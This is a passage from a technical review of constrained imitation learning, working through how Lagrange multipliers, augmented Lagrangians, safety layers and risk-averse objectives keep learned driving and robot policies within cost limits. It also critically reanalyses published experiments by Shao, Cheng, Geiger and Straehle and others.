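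This protection fails when there are two or more limits. Suppose an expert always takes an action that causes noise and vibration, each with a cost of 1 and a limit of 0.6. The learner can also take an action that causes only noise or one that causes only vibration. The best feasible policy takes the expert's action 20% of the time and each of the others 40%. By symmetry, the two multipliers are equal, so only the sum of the two costs matters at the saddle point. A policy that replaces all the vibration-only actions with noise-only ones has the same L, but its noise cost is 1, far above the limit. An entropy bonus breaks such ties by making the objective strictly convex, but it also moves the solution a little.

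### When the discriminator also has to learn

The damping calculation assumed that w is always optimal for the current policy. A real discriminator improves by gradient steps, just as the policy and the multiplier do. In the two-action problem, w can be a single number, the learned cost of fast relative to slow. The three-player objective for KL(ρ‖ρ_E) is then

wp − log(0.6e^w + 0.4) + λ(p − 0.3)

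This is linear in p, so the policy has lost its friction. Only w has any curvature, and at the saddle point that curvature is 0.21. If all three players follow their gradients at the same speed, small deviations have rates r that solve

r³ + 0.21r² + 2r + 0.21 = 0

One solution is about −0.11. The other two are complex, with a real part of −0.05, and describe an oscillation that shrinks by only about a fifth per cycle. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, this damping is too weak to stop the oscillation from growing, and its squared size increases by about 0.9% per step, almost as fast as in the return problem.

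Updating the discriminator faster restores the damping. If w moves 25 times as fast as p and λ, the oscillation shrinks by more than 90% per cycle in continuous time. But training the discriminator close to its optimum in every round takes more computation, and with few demonstrations it may learn to recognise those individually instead of the expert's behaviour. Optimistic steps or proportional control of λ therefore remain useful for adversarial imitation, even though its objective is curved.

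### When a network represents the policy

Neural network policies cause the same difficulty here as in the return problem, because their occupancy measures need not form a convex set. The divergence is still strictly convex in ρ, but two different networks can both minimize the Lagrangian at the same multiplier if no network can represent the average of their occupancy measures. Strict convexity therefore no longer guarantees a unique policy, a smooth dual function or a zero duality gap.

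A saddle point may give a suboptimal policy even when the network can represent the solution. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* gives an example with return as the objective. The restricted function classes contain an optimal policy, its occupancy measure and its value functions, yet the restricted Lagrangian has a saddle point whose policy isn't optimal. This happens because there are too few value functions for the inner maximisation to expose every violation of the flow constraints. With imitation, a discriminator of limited capacity may similarly fail to expose differences from the expert.

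Some methods avoid the multiplier but still depend on what the network can represent. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, alternate an imitation step with k safety steps, which pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. If the algorithm recomputes these targets at every safety step and each step moves the actions consistently towards the safe set, violations on the training states vanish as k grows logarithmically. If it holds the targets fixed, the guarantee requires a network that can represent them exactly. Cao and Borrelli report that the conditions of their analysis do not hold in their racing task.

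## Whether the expert meets the cost limit

The two-action expert goes fast 60% of the time, so a learner with a cost limit of 0.3 cannot copy it exactly. With a limit of 0.7, the expert would be feasible and an exact copy would solve the constrained problem, because the copy's cost is within the limit and its divergence from the expert is zero, the minimum. With no penalty on cost, the learner minimises only this divergence, so the copy and λ* = 0 form a saddle point and the constraint is redundant in theory.

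If the expert's cost is below the limit, complementary slackness makes zero the only optimal multiplier. If its cost equals the limit, the set of optimal multipliers depends on the divergence. With KL(ρ‖ρ_E), zero is still the only optimal multiplier, because a small departure from the expert raises the divergence only in proportion to the square of the departure. With total variation and a limit of 0.6, every multiplier λ from 0 to 1 is optimal in the two-action problem.

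### Why the limit may still bind

One reason is a shortage of demonstrations. In a recording of 20 independent steps, the two-action expert has about a 13% chance of going fast 15 times or more, which puts the recorded rate above the limit of 0.7 even though the expert's true rate is within it. If the recording has 16 fast steps, an imitator without a limit would learn p = 0.8, while one with the limit would learn p = 0.7, which is closer to the expert's true rate.

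This holds in general for KL(ρ‖ρ̂), where ρ̂ is the estimate of ρ_E from the recordings. Let ρ* be the feasible occupancy measure with the smallest divergence from ρ̂. Moving from ρ* towards the real ρ_E, which is also feasible, can't lower the divergence, so Σ (ρ_E − ρ*) log(ρ*/ρ̂) ≥ 0. Rearranging gives

KL(ρ_E‖ρ̂) ≥ KL(ρ_E‖ρ*) + KL(ρ*‖ρ̂)

A binding cost limit brings the learner closer to the real expert, as measured by KL(ρ_E‖·), if the expert meets that limit.

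A learner can also exceed the expert's cost because it matches the expert imperfectly. If costs lie between 0 and 1, a learner at total variation distance 0.05 from the expert can cost up to 0.05 more per step. Over a 1,000-step episode, the difference can reach 50, about the same as the entire cost of the expert that Shao and colleagues used on the PointGoal task (51.1). When they ran adversarial imitation without a cost term on 12 tasks, the learner exceeded the expert's average cost in every one, by amounts ranging from 2% on Hopper to 72% on HalfCheetah.

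Cao and Borrelli's racing expert left the track limits or turned too far from the road's direction in 31 of 120 episodes. A safety filter, which replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one that it can certify as safe, removed all of these violations. When they cloned the filtered expert and ran the clones without a filter, the clones violated the limits in 24 of 360 episodes.

An entropy bonus can make the limit bind even with unlimited data, because it pulls the learner towards using all actions equally. For a cautious expert, that means more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an expert goes fast 10% of the time and the limit is 0.1. With D = KL(ρ‖ρ_E) and a bonus of weight β, the learner without a limit settles where

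log(p/(1−p)) = −(log 9)/(1+β)

This gives p ≈ 0.12 for β = 0.1 and p = 0.25 for β = 1. Holding p at 0.1 then takes a multiplier of β log 9, which is about 0.22 for β = 0.1 and 2.20 for β = 1. Shao and colleagues include the bonus in their objective but list a weight of zero for it in their experiments.

The learner may also have a different body from the expert, or act in a different environment. Andrews and colleagues mention a robot that learns to walk from recordings of humans. The expert's occupancy measure may then violate the learner's flow constraints, so the divergence can't reach zero, and the robot's closest match may involve more falls. Even a perfect copy can exceed the cost limit. If the expert's better brakes reduce its cost of going fast from 1 to 0.4, its expected cost is 0.24, which meets a limit of 0.3. A learner with ordinary brakes that copies it has an expected cost of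 0.6.

### A limit from the designer or from the expert

In the methods described so far, a designer sets the cost limit. Shao and colleagues consider a learner that can measure cost but is not given a limit, as when sensors report a battery's temperature but nobody has specified the safe range. They set the limit to the average cost of the expert's recorded episodes. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) similarly assumes that the demonstrator obeys the constraints but does not state them.

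A cost limit set at the expert's average is achievable, at least for a learner with the same body and environment. A designer who picks a limit without knowing what is possible may rule out every policy. A limit taken from the expert can keep the learner from becoming more dangerous than the expert, but it still allows as much damage as the expert did, and it can't be used to detect whether the expert was dangerous.

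Unlike a designer's limit, such a limit also can't correct sampling errors. If the algorithm computes the limit from the same recordings and weights as the estimate ρ̂, then ρ̂ meets it exactly. In the recording with 16 fast steps out of 20, the limit would be 0.8, and the learner would go fast 80% of the time.

The constraint adds an extra penalty for exceeding the expert's cost. Shao and colleagues include the multiplier term in their measure of distance from the expert. After maximisation over λ ≥ 0, this term is infinite if the learner's cost is higher than the expert's and zero otherwise. A learner that can't match the expert in every respect must therefore either err in something other than cost or have a lower cost than the expert.

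The limit itself is uncertain. Shao and colleagues recorded ten episodes per task. If the spreads they report are standard deviations between episodes, the standard error of the average is the spread divided by √10:

| Task | Expert's cost per episode | Spread | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 433.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| PointGoal | 51.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d | 130.1 | 21.1 | 6.7 |
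| Ant | 653.2 | 78.8 | 24.9 |

On Walker2d, the 95% confidence interval for the expert's true average cost is about 115 to 145. The error is small in most tasks because their costs vary little between episodes. Rare disasters would make it much larger. If the expert's costs followed the earlier rare-disaster pattern, with a mean of 25, there would be a 78% chance that ten recordings contained no disaster, in which case the limit would be 0.

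The 2023 method by Cheng and colleagues requires a limit below the cost of the expert's lowest-cost episode, so Shao and colleagues set the limit for that method at 90% of the lowest recorded cost. If episode costs are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. On Walker2d, the limit would then be about 88, a third below the expert's average. Recording more episodes tends to lower the minimum and so tighten the limit, even if the expert stays the same.

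### An expert over the limit

If the limit is below the expert's cost, the learner cannot copy the expert exactly. This is common, since human drivers sometimes speed or drift out of their lane, as Andrews and colleagues point out. The solution is then the feasible behaviour closest to the expert's, and λ* is the rate at which the smallest achievable divergence from the expert rises as the limit tightens. In the solved example with KL(ρ‖ρ_E), λ* ≈ 1.25, so tightening the limit from 0.30 to 0.29 would raise that divergence by about 0.0125.

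The price starts at zero and rises as the limit tightens. In a problem with one state, suppose the expert exceeds the limit by a small amount e, and its cost varies between steps with variance σ². Exponential tilting lowers the expected cost at a rate of σ² per unit of λ, so

λ* ≈ e/σ² and D ≈ e²/(2σ²)

Halving the excess halves the Lagrange multiplier and cuts the loss of imitation to a quarter. A small correction therefore reduces imitation only slightly if the expert's behaviour varies enough to include safer actions. If the expert always does the same thing, σ² is zero, and reweighting its actions cannot lower the cost.

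Neither λ* nor the divergence measures how well the learner does the task. In the racing experiment, the filter removed every violation and lengthened the expert's average lap by less than 1%, from 5.171 to 5.219 seconds. Performance may fall only slightly after a large change in behaviour, or severely after a small one.

When λ* is positive, complementary slackness also puts the learner's cost exactly at the limit. Suppose an expert runs a red light at one junction in ten, and the limit allows one in twenty. The learner will run the light at one junction in twenty, even if stopping every time would get it to its destination just as well, because that would resemble the expert less. A designer who wants no red lights run must set the limit to zero.

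Another approach is to correct the recordings before imitating them. For a squared-error cloning loss and a convex set of safe actions in each state, Cao and Borrelli show that the optimal policy under the constraint takes the safe action nearest to the expert's. Cloning the corrected recordings therefore has the same optimal policy as cloning under the constraint. The learned policies differ when the network can't fit the corrected actions exactly. Ordinary regression penalizes an error towards danger as much as an equal error away from it, which helps explain how clones of a safe expert can be unsafe.

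### When no policy meets every limit

A limit may be lower than any policy can achieve, or two limits may conflict. If every policy exceeds a limit by at least ξ > 0, as in the earlier example where going slow has a cost of 0.4 and the limit is 0.3, the ordinary update raises λ by at least ηξ in every round. No finite λ maximizes the dual function either, because D is never negative and so g(λ) is at least ξλ. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes the usual procedure as increasing λ until the policy satisfies the constraint, but here no policy does, so λ grows without bound. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that a separate multiplier for each state diverges in the same way. Analyses of the method often exclude such problems by assuming Slater's condition, as *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) does.

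With a single limit and exact best responses, the growth of λ would not harm the policy. The divergence would matter less and less relative to the cost, so the learner would approach the lowest possible cost and, among the policies that achieve it, the one nearest to the expert. But neural networks train poorly when λ keeps growing. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test in which one constraint went unmet for a long time, and its multiplier grew until the error of the network that predicts future rewards diverged and performance collapsed.

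Normalising the multipliers kept both the multipliers and the prediction error bounded in that test. Stooke and colleagues' rescaled gradient also limits the size of updates, but at λ = 99 it gives the original objective only 1% of the weight. The learner may therefore stop imitating long before it finds the best compromise.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests a large upper bound on λ instead. The bound then becomes a fixed penalty weight, and the result depends on its size. In the example where going slow has a cost of 0.4 and the objective is KL(ρ‖ρ_E), a learner with a bound of 2 still goes fast in 31% of steps, at an expected cost of 0.59. With a bound of 10, it goes fast in less than 0.5% of steps, and the expected cost is close to 0.4.

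### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method combines the multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Write e(ρ) = ⟨ρ,c⟩ − d for the excess cost and κ > 0 for the weight of the penalty. Each round first finds the policy that minimises

D(ρ‖ρ_E) + [ max(0, λ + κe(ρ))² − λ² ] / (2κ)

and then replaces λ with max(0, λ + κe(ρ)), using the new policy. While λ + κe is positive, the second term equals λe + κe²/2, which is the ordinary charge for cost plus the penalty. The slope of this term is λ + κe, the value that λ will take at the end of the round. The policy therefore responds to the new price at once, instead of one round late.

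Cao and Borrelli prove that a quadratic penalty alone, with any finite weight, leaves the learner over the cost limit if the limit conflicts with imitation. The penalty's gradient is zero at the constrained optimum, so it can't offset the gradient of the imitation objective there. The violation shrinks only in inverse proportion to the weight. In the augmented Lagrangian, the multiplier term provides the offsetting gradient, so the penalty weight κ can stay moderate.

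Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, study convex problems with no feasible solution. The multipliers still grow without bound, but the violation converges to the smallest possible one. Under mild conditions, the solutions also converge to those of the closest feasible problem, which has the same objective but loosens the limits by the smallest amount that makes them achievable. With several limits, "smallest" means the smallest sum of squared violations.

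If going slow has a cost of 0.4 and the limit is 0.3, the lowest limit any policy can meet is 0.4, and only always going slow meets it. The policy settles on this behaviour, while the multiplier λ keeps rising by about 0.1κ per round. A designer can therefore recognise an impossible limit by a linear rise in λ, and the slope divided by κ gives how much the limit must rise.

The theorem covers imitation in finite problems when the variable is the occupancy measure ρ, because the set of valid ρ is bounded and the cost limits are linear in ρ. It requires that the divergence be finite at the closest feasible policy and that each round be solved accurately, with errors that shrink fast enough. If κ is constant, the violation after K rounds is then within order 1/√K of its minimum.

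### Braking for a pedestrian

Minimising the sum of squared violations treats all constraints alike, which is a poor choice when one protects lives and another protects comfort. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya's method for imitation therefore uses two penalty weights, κ_B for high-priority constraints and κ_A for the others, and lets the ratio κ_A/κ_B go to zero. They prove that, if some policy satisfies the high-priority constraints, the learner converges to a policy that satisfies them exactly, violates the others as little as possible given that, and imitates the expert as closely as possible among the policies that meet both conditions.

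The reason is short. Let s_A and s_B be the sizes of the violations that minimise κ_A s_A² + κ_B s_B², and let m be the smallest low-priority violation that is possible when s_B = 0. Since that option is available,

κ_A s_A² + κ_B s_B² ≤ κ_A m²

Hence s_B² ≤ (κ_A/κ_B)m², which goes to zero, and s_A is at most m. The proof also requires the algorithm to track these minimisers as the weights change. Andrews and colleagues extend this step from the single-weight case without working it out in full.

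A simulated car on an oval track illustrates the method. A pedestrian may suddenly appear at a crossing, and the expert then brakes at a random rate between 2 and 3. The low-priority constraint limits total acceleration to 2.5. The high-priority constraint requires a car with speed v and free distance x to brake at a rate of at least v²/(2x), enough to stop in time. At a speed of 1.9 and a distance of 0.6, that is about 3.0, so no action satisfies both constraints. Discarding the recordings where this happens would remove the expert's behaviour in the situations that matter most.

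The two constraints and the squared-error cloning loss all apply to the network's actions in the recorded states. The problem is therefore convex in those actions and avoids the duality gap that a limit on expected cost can create for cloning. However, nothing constrains the states the car reaches on its own.

Andrews and colleagues trained on 1,000 expert trajectories and tested the learned policies in 2,000 simulated runs:

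| Policy | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Pedestrian constraint first, then acceleration | 0% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints with equal priority | 14% |

The policy trained with only the acceleration limit hit more pedestrians than the expert did, because the limit prevented the car from braking as hard as the expert sometimes had.

With equal priority, the result also depends on the units. The experiment expresses the acceleration limit in squared units, as a² − 2.5² ≤ 0 when the car drives straight, but the braking rule in plain units. In the state above, a braking rate of about 2.52 minimizes the sum of squared violations. If both constraints used plain units, the rate would be 2.75, halfway between the limit of 2.5 and the 3 that the braking rule requires. The hierarchical method ended training with κ_A/κ_B = 1/45, and the same calculation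 with that ratio gives 2.80, although in training the balance also depends on how the loss averages over samples. The braking rule's priority was therefore strong but not yet absolute, and the safety margin around the pedestrian may have covered the difference.

Zero collisions in 2,000 runs rule out a collision rate above about 0.15% with 95% confidence, for that one policy under the conditions tested. The results don't show how much performance varies across repeated training runs. The comparison also leaves out ordinary multiplier updates and a large fixed penalty on the pedestrian constraint. It supports giving that constraint priority, but it doesn't show that the augmented Lagrangian is the only way.

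The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiment. It assumes a convex set of policies, and the functions a neural network can represent don't form one. Weight decay, the regulariser in the experiment, is convex in the network's weights but not in its outputs. The theorem also requires each round to come close to the true minimum, which 5,000 gradient steps on a network cannot guarantee. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge the lack of convexity and argue that the convex analysis is still informative in practice.

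## Experiments on imitation under a cost limit

In the pedestrian experiment, the constraints applied to single actions in recorded states. Few experiments combine imitation with a limit on expected cost, the kind of limit the Lagrangian method was built for. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset*, aim to let a designer choose that limit freely. They point out that most safe imitation methods learn a policy about as safe as the expert, even when the application needs a different level of safety.

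The method is the three-player game described earlier. Under the current multiplier, the algorithm trains the discriminator and then the policy. The experiments use the same demonstrations for every cost limit. In the two-action problem, limits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 require multipliers of about 0.20, 0.65 and 1.58 with an ideal discriminator, so a designer who set the penalty weight by hand would have to retune it for each limit.

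Cheng and colleagues support the method by analyzing its convergence and safety and by testing it in Safety Gym. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Towards Viable Imitation Learning*, Cheng writes that the learned policies are theoretically guaranteed to satisfy the prescribed limit. Cheng also describes adversarial training as unstable, and a guarantee about the solution is of little use when a run fails to converge.

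### Three ways to keep to the expert's cost

Shao and colleagues set the limit at the expert's average cost and compare three algorithms. The basic one updates the discriminator, the policy and the multiplier in turn. It updates the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities.

The multiplier λ starts at 0.01, so cost has almost no effect on the first policies. Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, then updates λ. While the gradient keeps its sign and roughly its size, λ changes by about the learning rate, here 0.05 per round. It therefore rises hardly faster when a policy is far over the limit than when it is slightly over. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, which uses similar dual updates, notes that such methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value.

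Like the misplaced entropy bonus mentioned earlier, an error in the printed multiplier update could mislead a reader who wants to reproduce the method. The update omits the floor at zero that the derivation requires. Without that floor, the multiplier would become negative if the learner stayed below the expert's cost for long enough, and the objective would then reward the learner for incurring cost.

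The meta-gradient version splits each batch of data, 70% for the usual updates and 30% for an extra adjustment of λ that lowers the loss

E[ (A_r(s,a) − λc(s,a))² ]

Here A_r is the reward advantage, computed from the discriminator's output. Costs in these tasks are 0 or 1, so the loss is smallest when λ equals Ā, the average reward advantage of the costly actions. With λ at this value, costly actions have no net advantage on average.

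The cost limit does not appear in this loss, so the extra step can pull λ away from its optimal value. The size of the effect is easy to estimate if both steps are plain gradient steps with the same learning rate, as in the printed algorithm. If a share f of the learner's steps are costly, λ settles when

learner's cost per episode − expert's cost per episode = 2f(λ − Ā)

With f = 0.05 and λ one unit above Ā, the learner's final cost is only 0.1 per episode over the limit. The extra step acts much like the quadratic penalty on λ in the regularised method of Ding and colleagues. It damps the multiplier and shifts the solution slightly, which may be why it helps.

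The third algorithm has no multiplier. If the learner's average cost is within the limit, it takes a step towards the expert, and otherwise it takes a step that only lowers cost. If a share q of plain gradient steps go to lowering cost, the policy still stops drifting where the two gradients balance, as it would with a multiplier of q/(1−q). In the solved example with λ* ≈ 1.25, about 56% of steps would have to lower cost. TRPO complicates this by making all steps about equally long, so the policy moves back and forth across the limit near the solution.

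### Results on twelve tasks

Shao and colleagues used six Safety Gym tasks, in which a point, car or Doggo robot must reach a goal or press buttons, and six locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the Safety Gym tasks, a step has a cost of 1 when the robot touches a hazard or presses a wrong button. In the locomotion tasks, a step has a cost of 1 when control effort, contact force or speed exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained the experts with constrained reinforcement learning, recorded ten demonstrations per task, and ran every algorithm with five random seeds.

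The table shows five of the tasks. The first number in each cell is the learner's return as a percentage of the expert's, and the second is how far the learner's average cost per episode exceeded the expert's.

| Task | Plain adversarial imitation | Cheng and colleagues | Basic Lagrangian | Meta-gradient | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 95 / 392 | 52 / 1.1 | 44 / 0 | 81 / 0 | 53 / 0 |
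| PointGoal1 | 95 / 7.3 | 95 / 9.0 | 94 / 9.6 | 95 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | 61 / 18.0 | 59 / 13.3 | 58 / 1.3 | 52 / 13.3 | 42 / 0 |
| Walker2d | 99 / 10.2 | 99 / 7.0 | 99 / 1.3 | 99 / 2.3 | 97 / 0 |
| Humanoid | 123 / 73.5 | 86 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 96 / 2.9 | 82 / 0 |

The case for a cost term is clearest in HalfCheetah. Plain imitation recovered 95% of the expert's return, but its cost was 940 per episode, compared with the expert's 548. Both Lagrangian versions stayed within the cost limit, but the meta-gradient version recovered 81% of the expert's return and the basic version only 44%, so the method of updating λ made a large difference.

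An episode of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so plain imitation exceeded the effort threshold in 94% of steps and the expert in 55%. This difference of 0.39 in cost per step means that the total variation distance between their undiscounted occupancy measures was at least 0.39, so their behaviour was very different despite similar returns. The hard threshold probably contributed to the difference in cost, because when an expert stays just below the threshold, a learner that pushes slightly harder incurs a cost on nearly every step. According to *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025), maximising imitation accuracy alone can lead to unsafe manoeuvres, especially when the network can't clone the expert perfectly.

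Return is a poor measure of imitation. On Humanoid, plain imitation achieved 123% of the expert's return by incurring 36% more cost than the expert. Shao and colleagues count any score of 100 or more as proficient imitation, even though this learner incurred cost that the expert had avoided. They report no direct measure of the distance between learner and expert, so the experiment doesn't show which method solved the constrained imitation problem best.

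A cost within the limit can be just as misleading, because a robot that hardly moves or soon falls over has few chances to incur cost. Behavioural cloning stayed within the limit on Hopper but recovered only 16% of the return. IQ-Learn, an imitation method without a discriminator, did so on several tasks but earned almost no return.

On PointGoal1, the basic Lagrangian method exceeded the expert's cost by 9.58 per episode, and the method of Cheng and colleagues exceeded it by 8.99. Plain imitation, which ignores cost, exceeded it by only 7.32. A policy at a saddle point cannot exceed its cost limit, so some of the training runs had not reached one.

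The same failure is clearer on Hopper. The limit for the method of Cheng and colleagues was 90% of the lowest recorded expert cost, so it was at most 390 on this task, but the learner's average cost was 441. The method's average cost exceeded the expert's on eight of the 12 tasks, although its limit was stricter than the expert's average. The comparison uses a rival team's implementation, which may not have used the best settings for the method.

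### What the spreads allow one to conclude

Shao and colleagues plot standard deviations for return and cost during training, but their table of final results gives a spread only for a combined score. This score is the return as a fraction of the expert's, minus a penalty for excess cost. On PointGoal1 the score was 0.35 ± 0.78 for plain imitation and 0.07 ± 0.73 for the basic Lagrangian. If the spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the difference of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.48, so it is no evidence that the multiplier lowered the score.

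The spreads are large partly because of how the score works, and the published formula does not describe it correctly. That formula subtracts 1.2 times the relative excess, which for plain imitation on HalfCheetah gives

0.95 − 1.2 × (392/548) ≈ 0.09

The table lists −5.91. A different rule reproduces almost all the listed scores. It penalizes only runs over the limit, subtracting K times the ratio of the run's cost to the expert's cost. The weight K is 4 on HalfCheetah, 1.2 on Hopper, Ant, Swimmer and Walker2d, and 1.1 on the rest, so a run that barely exceeds the limit loses at least 1.1 points, which is more than a perfect imitator's entire return.

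Because of the jump, the number of runs over the limit can be calculated from the scores. On PointGoal1, the scores imply that two of five runs exceeded the limit with plain imitation, three of five with the basic Lagrangian and none with the meta-gradient version. The apparent harm done by the multiplier is therefore a difference of one run. Even the difference between three runs and none is weak evidence, because if both methods were equally likely to exceed the limit, three violations would all come from the same method one time in six.

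On seven tasks, the fractions are multiples of one fifth, as expected with five seeds. On the other five tasks, they are closer to multiples of a quarter or a third, which suggests that some of those results come from fewer runs. The last column below covers only the seven tasks with fractions in fifths.

| Method | Average return, 12 tasks (% of expert's) | Tasks with no average excess, of 12 | Implied runs over the limit, of 35 |
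|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial imitation | 83 | 0 | 27 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 70 | 4 | 20 |
| Basic Lagrangian | 73 | 5 | 10 |
| Meta-gradient | 75 | 6 | 6 |
| Alternating | 65 | 7 | 4 |

Adding a cost term clearly reduces violations. The number of runs over the limit fell from 27 with plain imitation to 10 with the basic version, a drop far too large to be due to chance. On HalfCheetah, every run of plain imitation was over the limit and no run of the meta-gradient version was. The evidence doesn't show that the meta-gradient version is safer than the basic one, since the difference between 6 and 10 runs out of 35 could easily be due to chance. The alternating version looks safest but loses the most return.

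Shao and colleagues recommend the meta-gradient version overall. They also recommend, for each type of cost, the method that handled it best, such as the alternating version for speed limits. The speed-limit recommendation is based on two tasks. Picking the best of three methods after seeing the results also makes the group look better than any one method would on a new task.

### A safety layer inside the policy

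A stricter approach gives the policy no opportunity to choose an unsafe action. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, build a safety layer into a policy that imitates highway drivers. The network proposes an acceleration, and the layer then does the following:

1. It divides the possible accelerations into boxes on a grid.
2. It marks a box as safe if, after any action in it, the car still has an emergency brake or an evasive manoeuvre that avoids a collision whatever the other cars do within assumed physical limits.
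3. It keeps the proposed action if that action is in a safe box. Otherwise it maps the action into the nearest safe box.
4. It stores the fallback manoeuvre, and carries it out if the next step offers no safe box.

If the car has a safe action at the start, it always has either a new safe action or the stored manoeuvre, so it stays safe for the whole horizon. The method uses no multiplier and doesn't let safe runs offset dangerous ones.

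Training through the layer requires the probability density of the final action. Several proposals can lead to the same final action, one from each box that the layer maps there. The final action's density is therefore the sum of the proposals' densities, each corrected for how much the mapping stretches or shrinks its box. Adversarial imitation can then train the whole policy, including the layer.

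Geiger and Straehle prove that adding the layer only after training can make imitation much worse than training with it, although it is easier. If the learner trained with the layer is within total variation distance ε of the expert, its error over T steps is at most 2εT times the largest cost of a state. Adding the layer afterwards can produce an error that grows with εT².

In one example, a driver always keeps the same distance from the car ahead. The learner drifts too close with a small probability δ per step, but it has learned to recover by passing through a dangerous state. The added layer blocks that recovery and sends the car to the side strip, where the learner has no data and stays forever. With δ = 0.001, the learner spends about 5 of the first 100 steps stuck there, and about 370 of the first 1,000. Without the layer, it would be out of position for only about two steps in 1,000,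 though one of them would be dangerous.

The experiment used about 1,500 car trajectories that drones recorded over a straight section of motorway. The learner replaced one car while the others repeated their recorded movements. The table gives results for a policy that draws actions from a Gaussian distribution and for a more flexible one, a normalising flow. The error is the average distance from the real driver's position over four seconds.

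| Method | Bell curve: error | Bell curve: crashed or left road | Flow: error | Flow: crashed or left road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial imitation | 0.47 | 13% | 0.44 | 11% |
| Fixed penalty for collisions | 0.48 | 22% | 0.53 | 11% |
| Layer added after training | 0.60 | 0% | 0.59 | 0% |
| Layer in training, corner check | 0.59 | 0% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Layer in training, continuity check | 0.60 | 0% | 0.57 | 0% |

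The layer removed all crashes and increased the error by 26% to 32% when it was part of training. Training with the layer was barely better than adding it afterwards, so the error in this task was far from the quadratic worst case. The fixed collision penalty did not reduce crashes with either policy, and Geiger and Straehle suggest the small dataset may be one reason. They did not test an adaptive multiplier, so the experiment provides no comparison between safety layers and the Lagrangian method.

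The result of zero depends on several experimental choices. Geiger and Straehle removed starting states that were already unsafe and ignored cars behind the learner, and the recorded drivers could not react to the learner. The rigorous guarantee applies to the version that uses a continuity argument to extend safety from the centre of a box to the whole box. The version that checks only corners doesn't fully meet the conditions of its theorem.

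The grid limits the approach to problems with few action dimensions. Ten intervals per dimension give 100 boxes for a car with two accelerations, but a trillion for Doggo's 12 joints. A multiplier avoids this limit and requires neither a model of the dynamics nor bounds on what others may do.

*RAIL* (2024), short for reachability-aided imitation learning, applies a similar filter to robot policies. It had no collisions in simulated and real tests, and in some cases the filter improved performance. But tasks can take longer when the policy and the filter conflict. The filter also needs predictions of what the robot will observe after each action, which are hard to make when the robot works from images.

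### Imitating without the expert's worst failures

A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still have rare disasters. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) found in *RAIL* (risk-averse imitation learning) that adversarial imitation tends to make these disasters more common. They compared 250 trajectories from experts with 250 from imitators on tasks such as Hopper and Humanoid, scoring each by the expert's own cost function. The imitators' cost distributions had heavier tails, meaning more trajectories had a very high cost.

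Their remedy adds the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst trajectories, to the imitation objective:

minimise [imitation loss] + λ_CVaR · CVaR_0.9

With α = 0.9, the extra term covers the worst 10% of trajectories. The true cost is unknown during training, so the algorithm scores trajectories with the discriminator. The term therefore penalises the trajectories that look least like the expert's, even if they are harmless, and does not penalise dangerous behaviour that the learner copies from the expert.

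The weight λ_CVaR stays fixed, though it looks like a multiplier. A coarse search gave values of 0.25 for Reacher and Walker, 0.5 for HalfCheetah and Hopper, and 0.75 for Humanoid. Santara and colleagues report lower tail risk than plain adversarial imitation on these benchmarks. The method sets no limit on CVaR, so a designer can't tell from the weight how much tail risk will remain. The designer could know this with a stated limit and an adaptive multiplier, which Chow and colleagues use when maximising return, but only if a measured cost replaced the discriminator's score.

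Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead require the learner's risk profile to be at least as good as the expert's. This extends the idea of an expert-based cost limit to the tail of the cost distribution. The same weakness is worse here, because estimating a tail takes many more demonstrations than estimating an average. With 25 demonstrations, the number Santara and colleagues used on Hopper, the worst 10% consists of two or three episodes.

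### Learning only from recordings

All the methods with a multiplier in this section run their policies during training, so any violations before they meet the limit actually occur. Offline methods avoid this by learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Several recent offline methods also need no cost signal. Instead, a person labels a small number of trajectories as unacceptable, and the algorithm compares them with a larger unlabelled set to learn a score for unwanted behaviour. Some methods then give suspicious trajectories less weight and clone the rest, while others use the score as the cost in a Lagrangian.

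Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such methods can produce safer policies than earlier offline methods with little loss of return. The experiments also provide evidence that an algorithm can learn what to avoid from coarse labels. They provide less evidence about whether a multiplier can keep a policy's cost within a stated limit, because the algorithm never observes that cost and has to estimate it.

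An error in that estimate directly affects the policy. Suppose the learned cost of going fast in the two-action problem is 0.8 instead of 1. The multiplier λ stops rising when 0.8p = 0.3, so the learner goes fast in 37.5% of steps and its true cost is 25% above the limit. A learner that acts in the environment would measure the excess and keep raising λ, but the offline learner does not, because its estimated cost equals the limit.

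Labelling whole trajectories adds another error, because the label also covers harmless steps. An unacceptable drive may consist of 500 harmless steps and one collision. If all the drives marked unacceptable took place at night, the score may penalise darkness as well as collisions. Adding unmarked recordings of safe night driving, rather than more marked drives from the same nights, would correct this.

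## Staying close to the expert as the constraint

Sometimes nobody can supply even a rough label for unwanted behaviour. A designer may know what the task rewards and trust an expert's conduct, but have no list of the harms the expert avoids. Distance from the expert can then replace the cost in the constraint:

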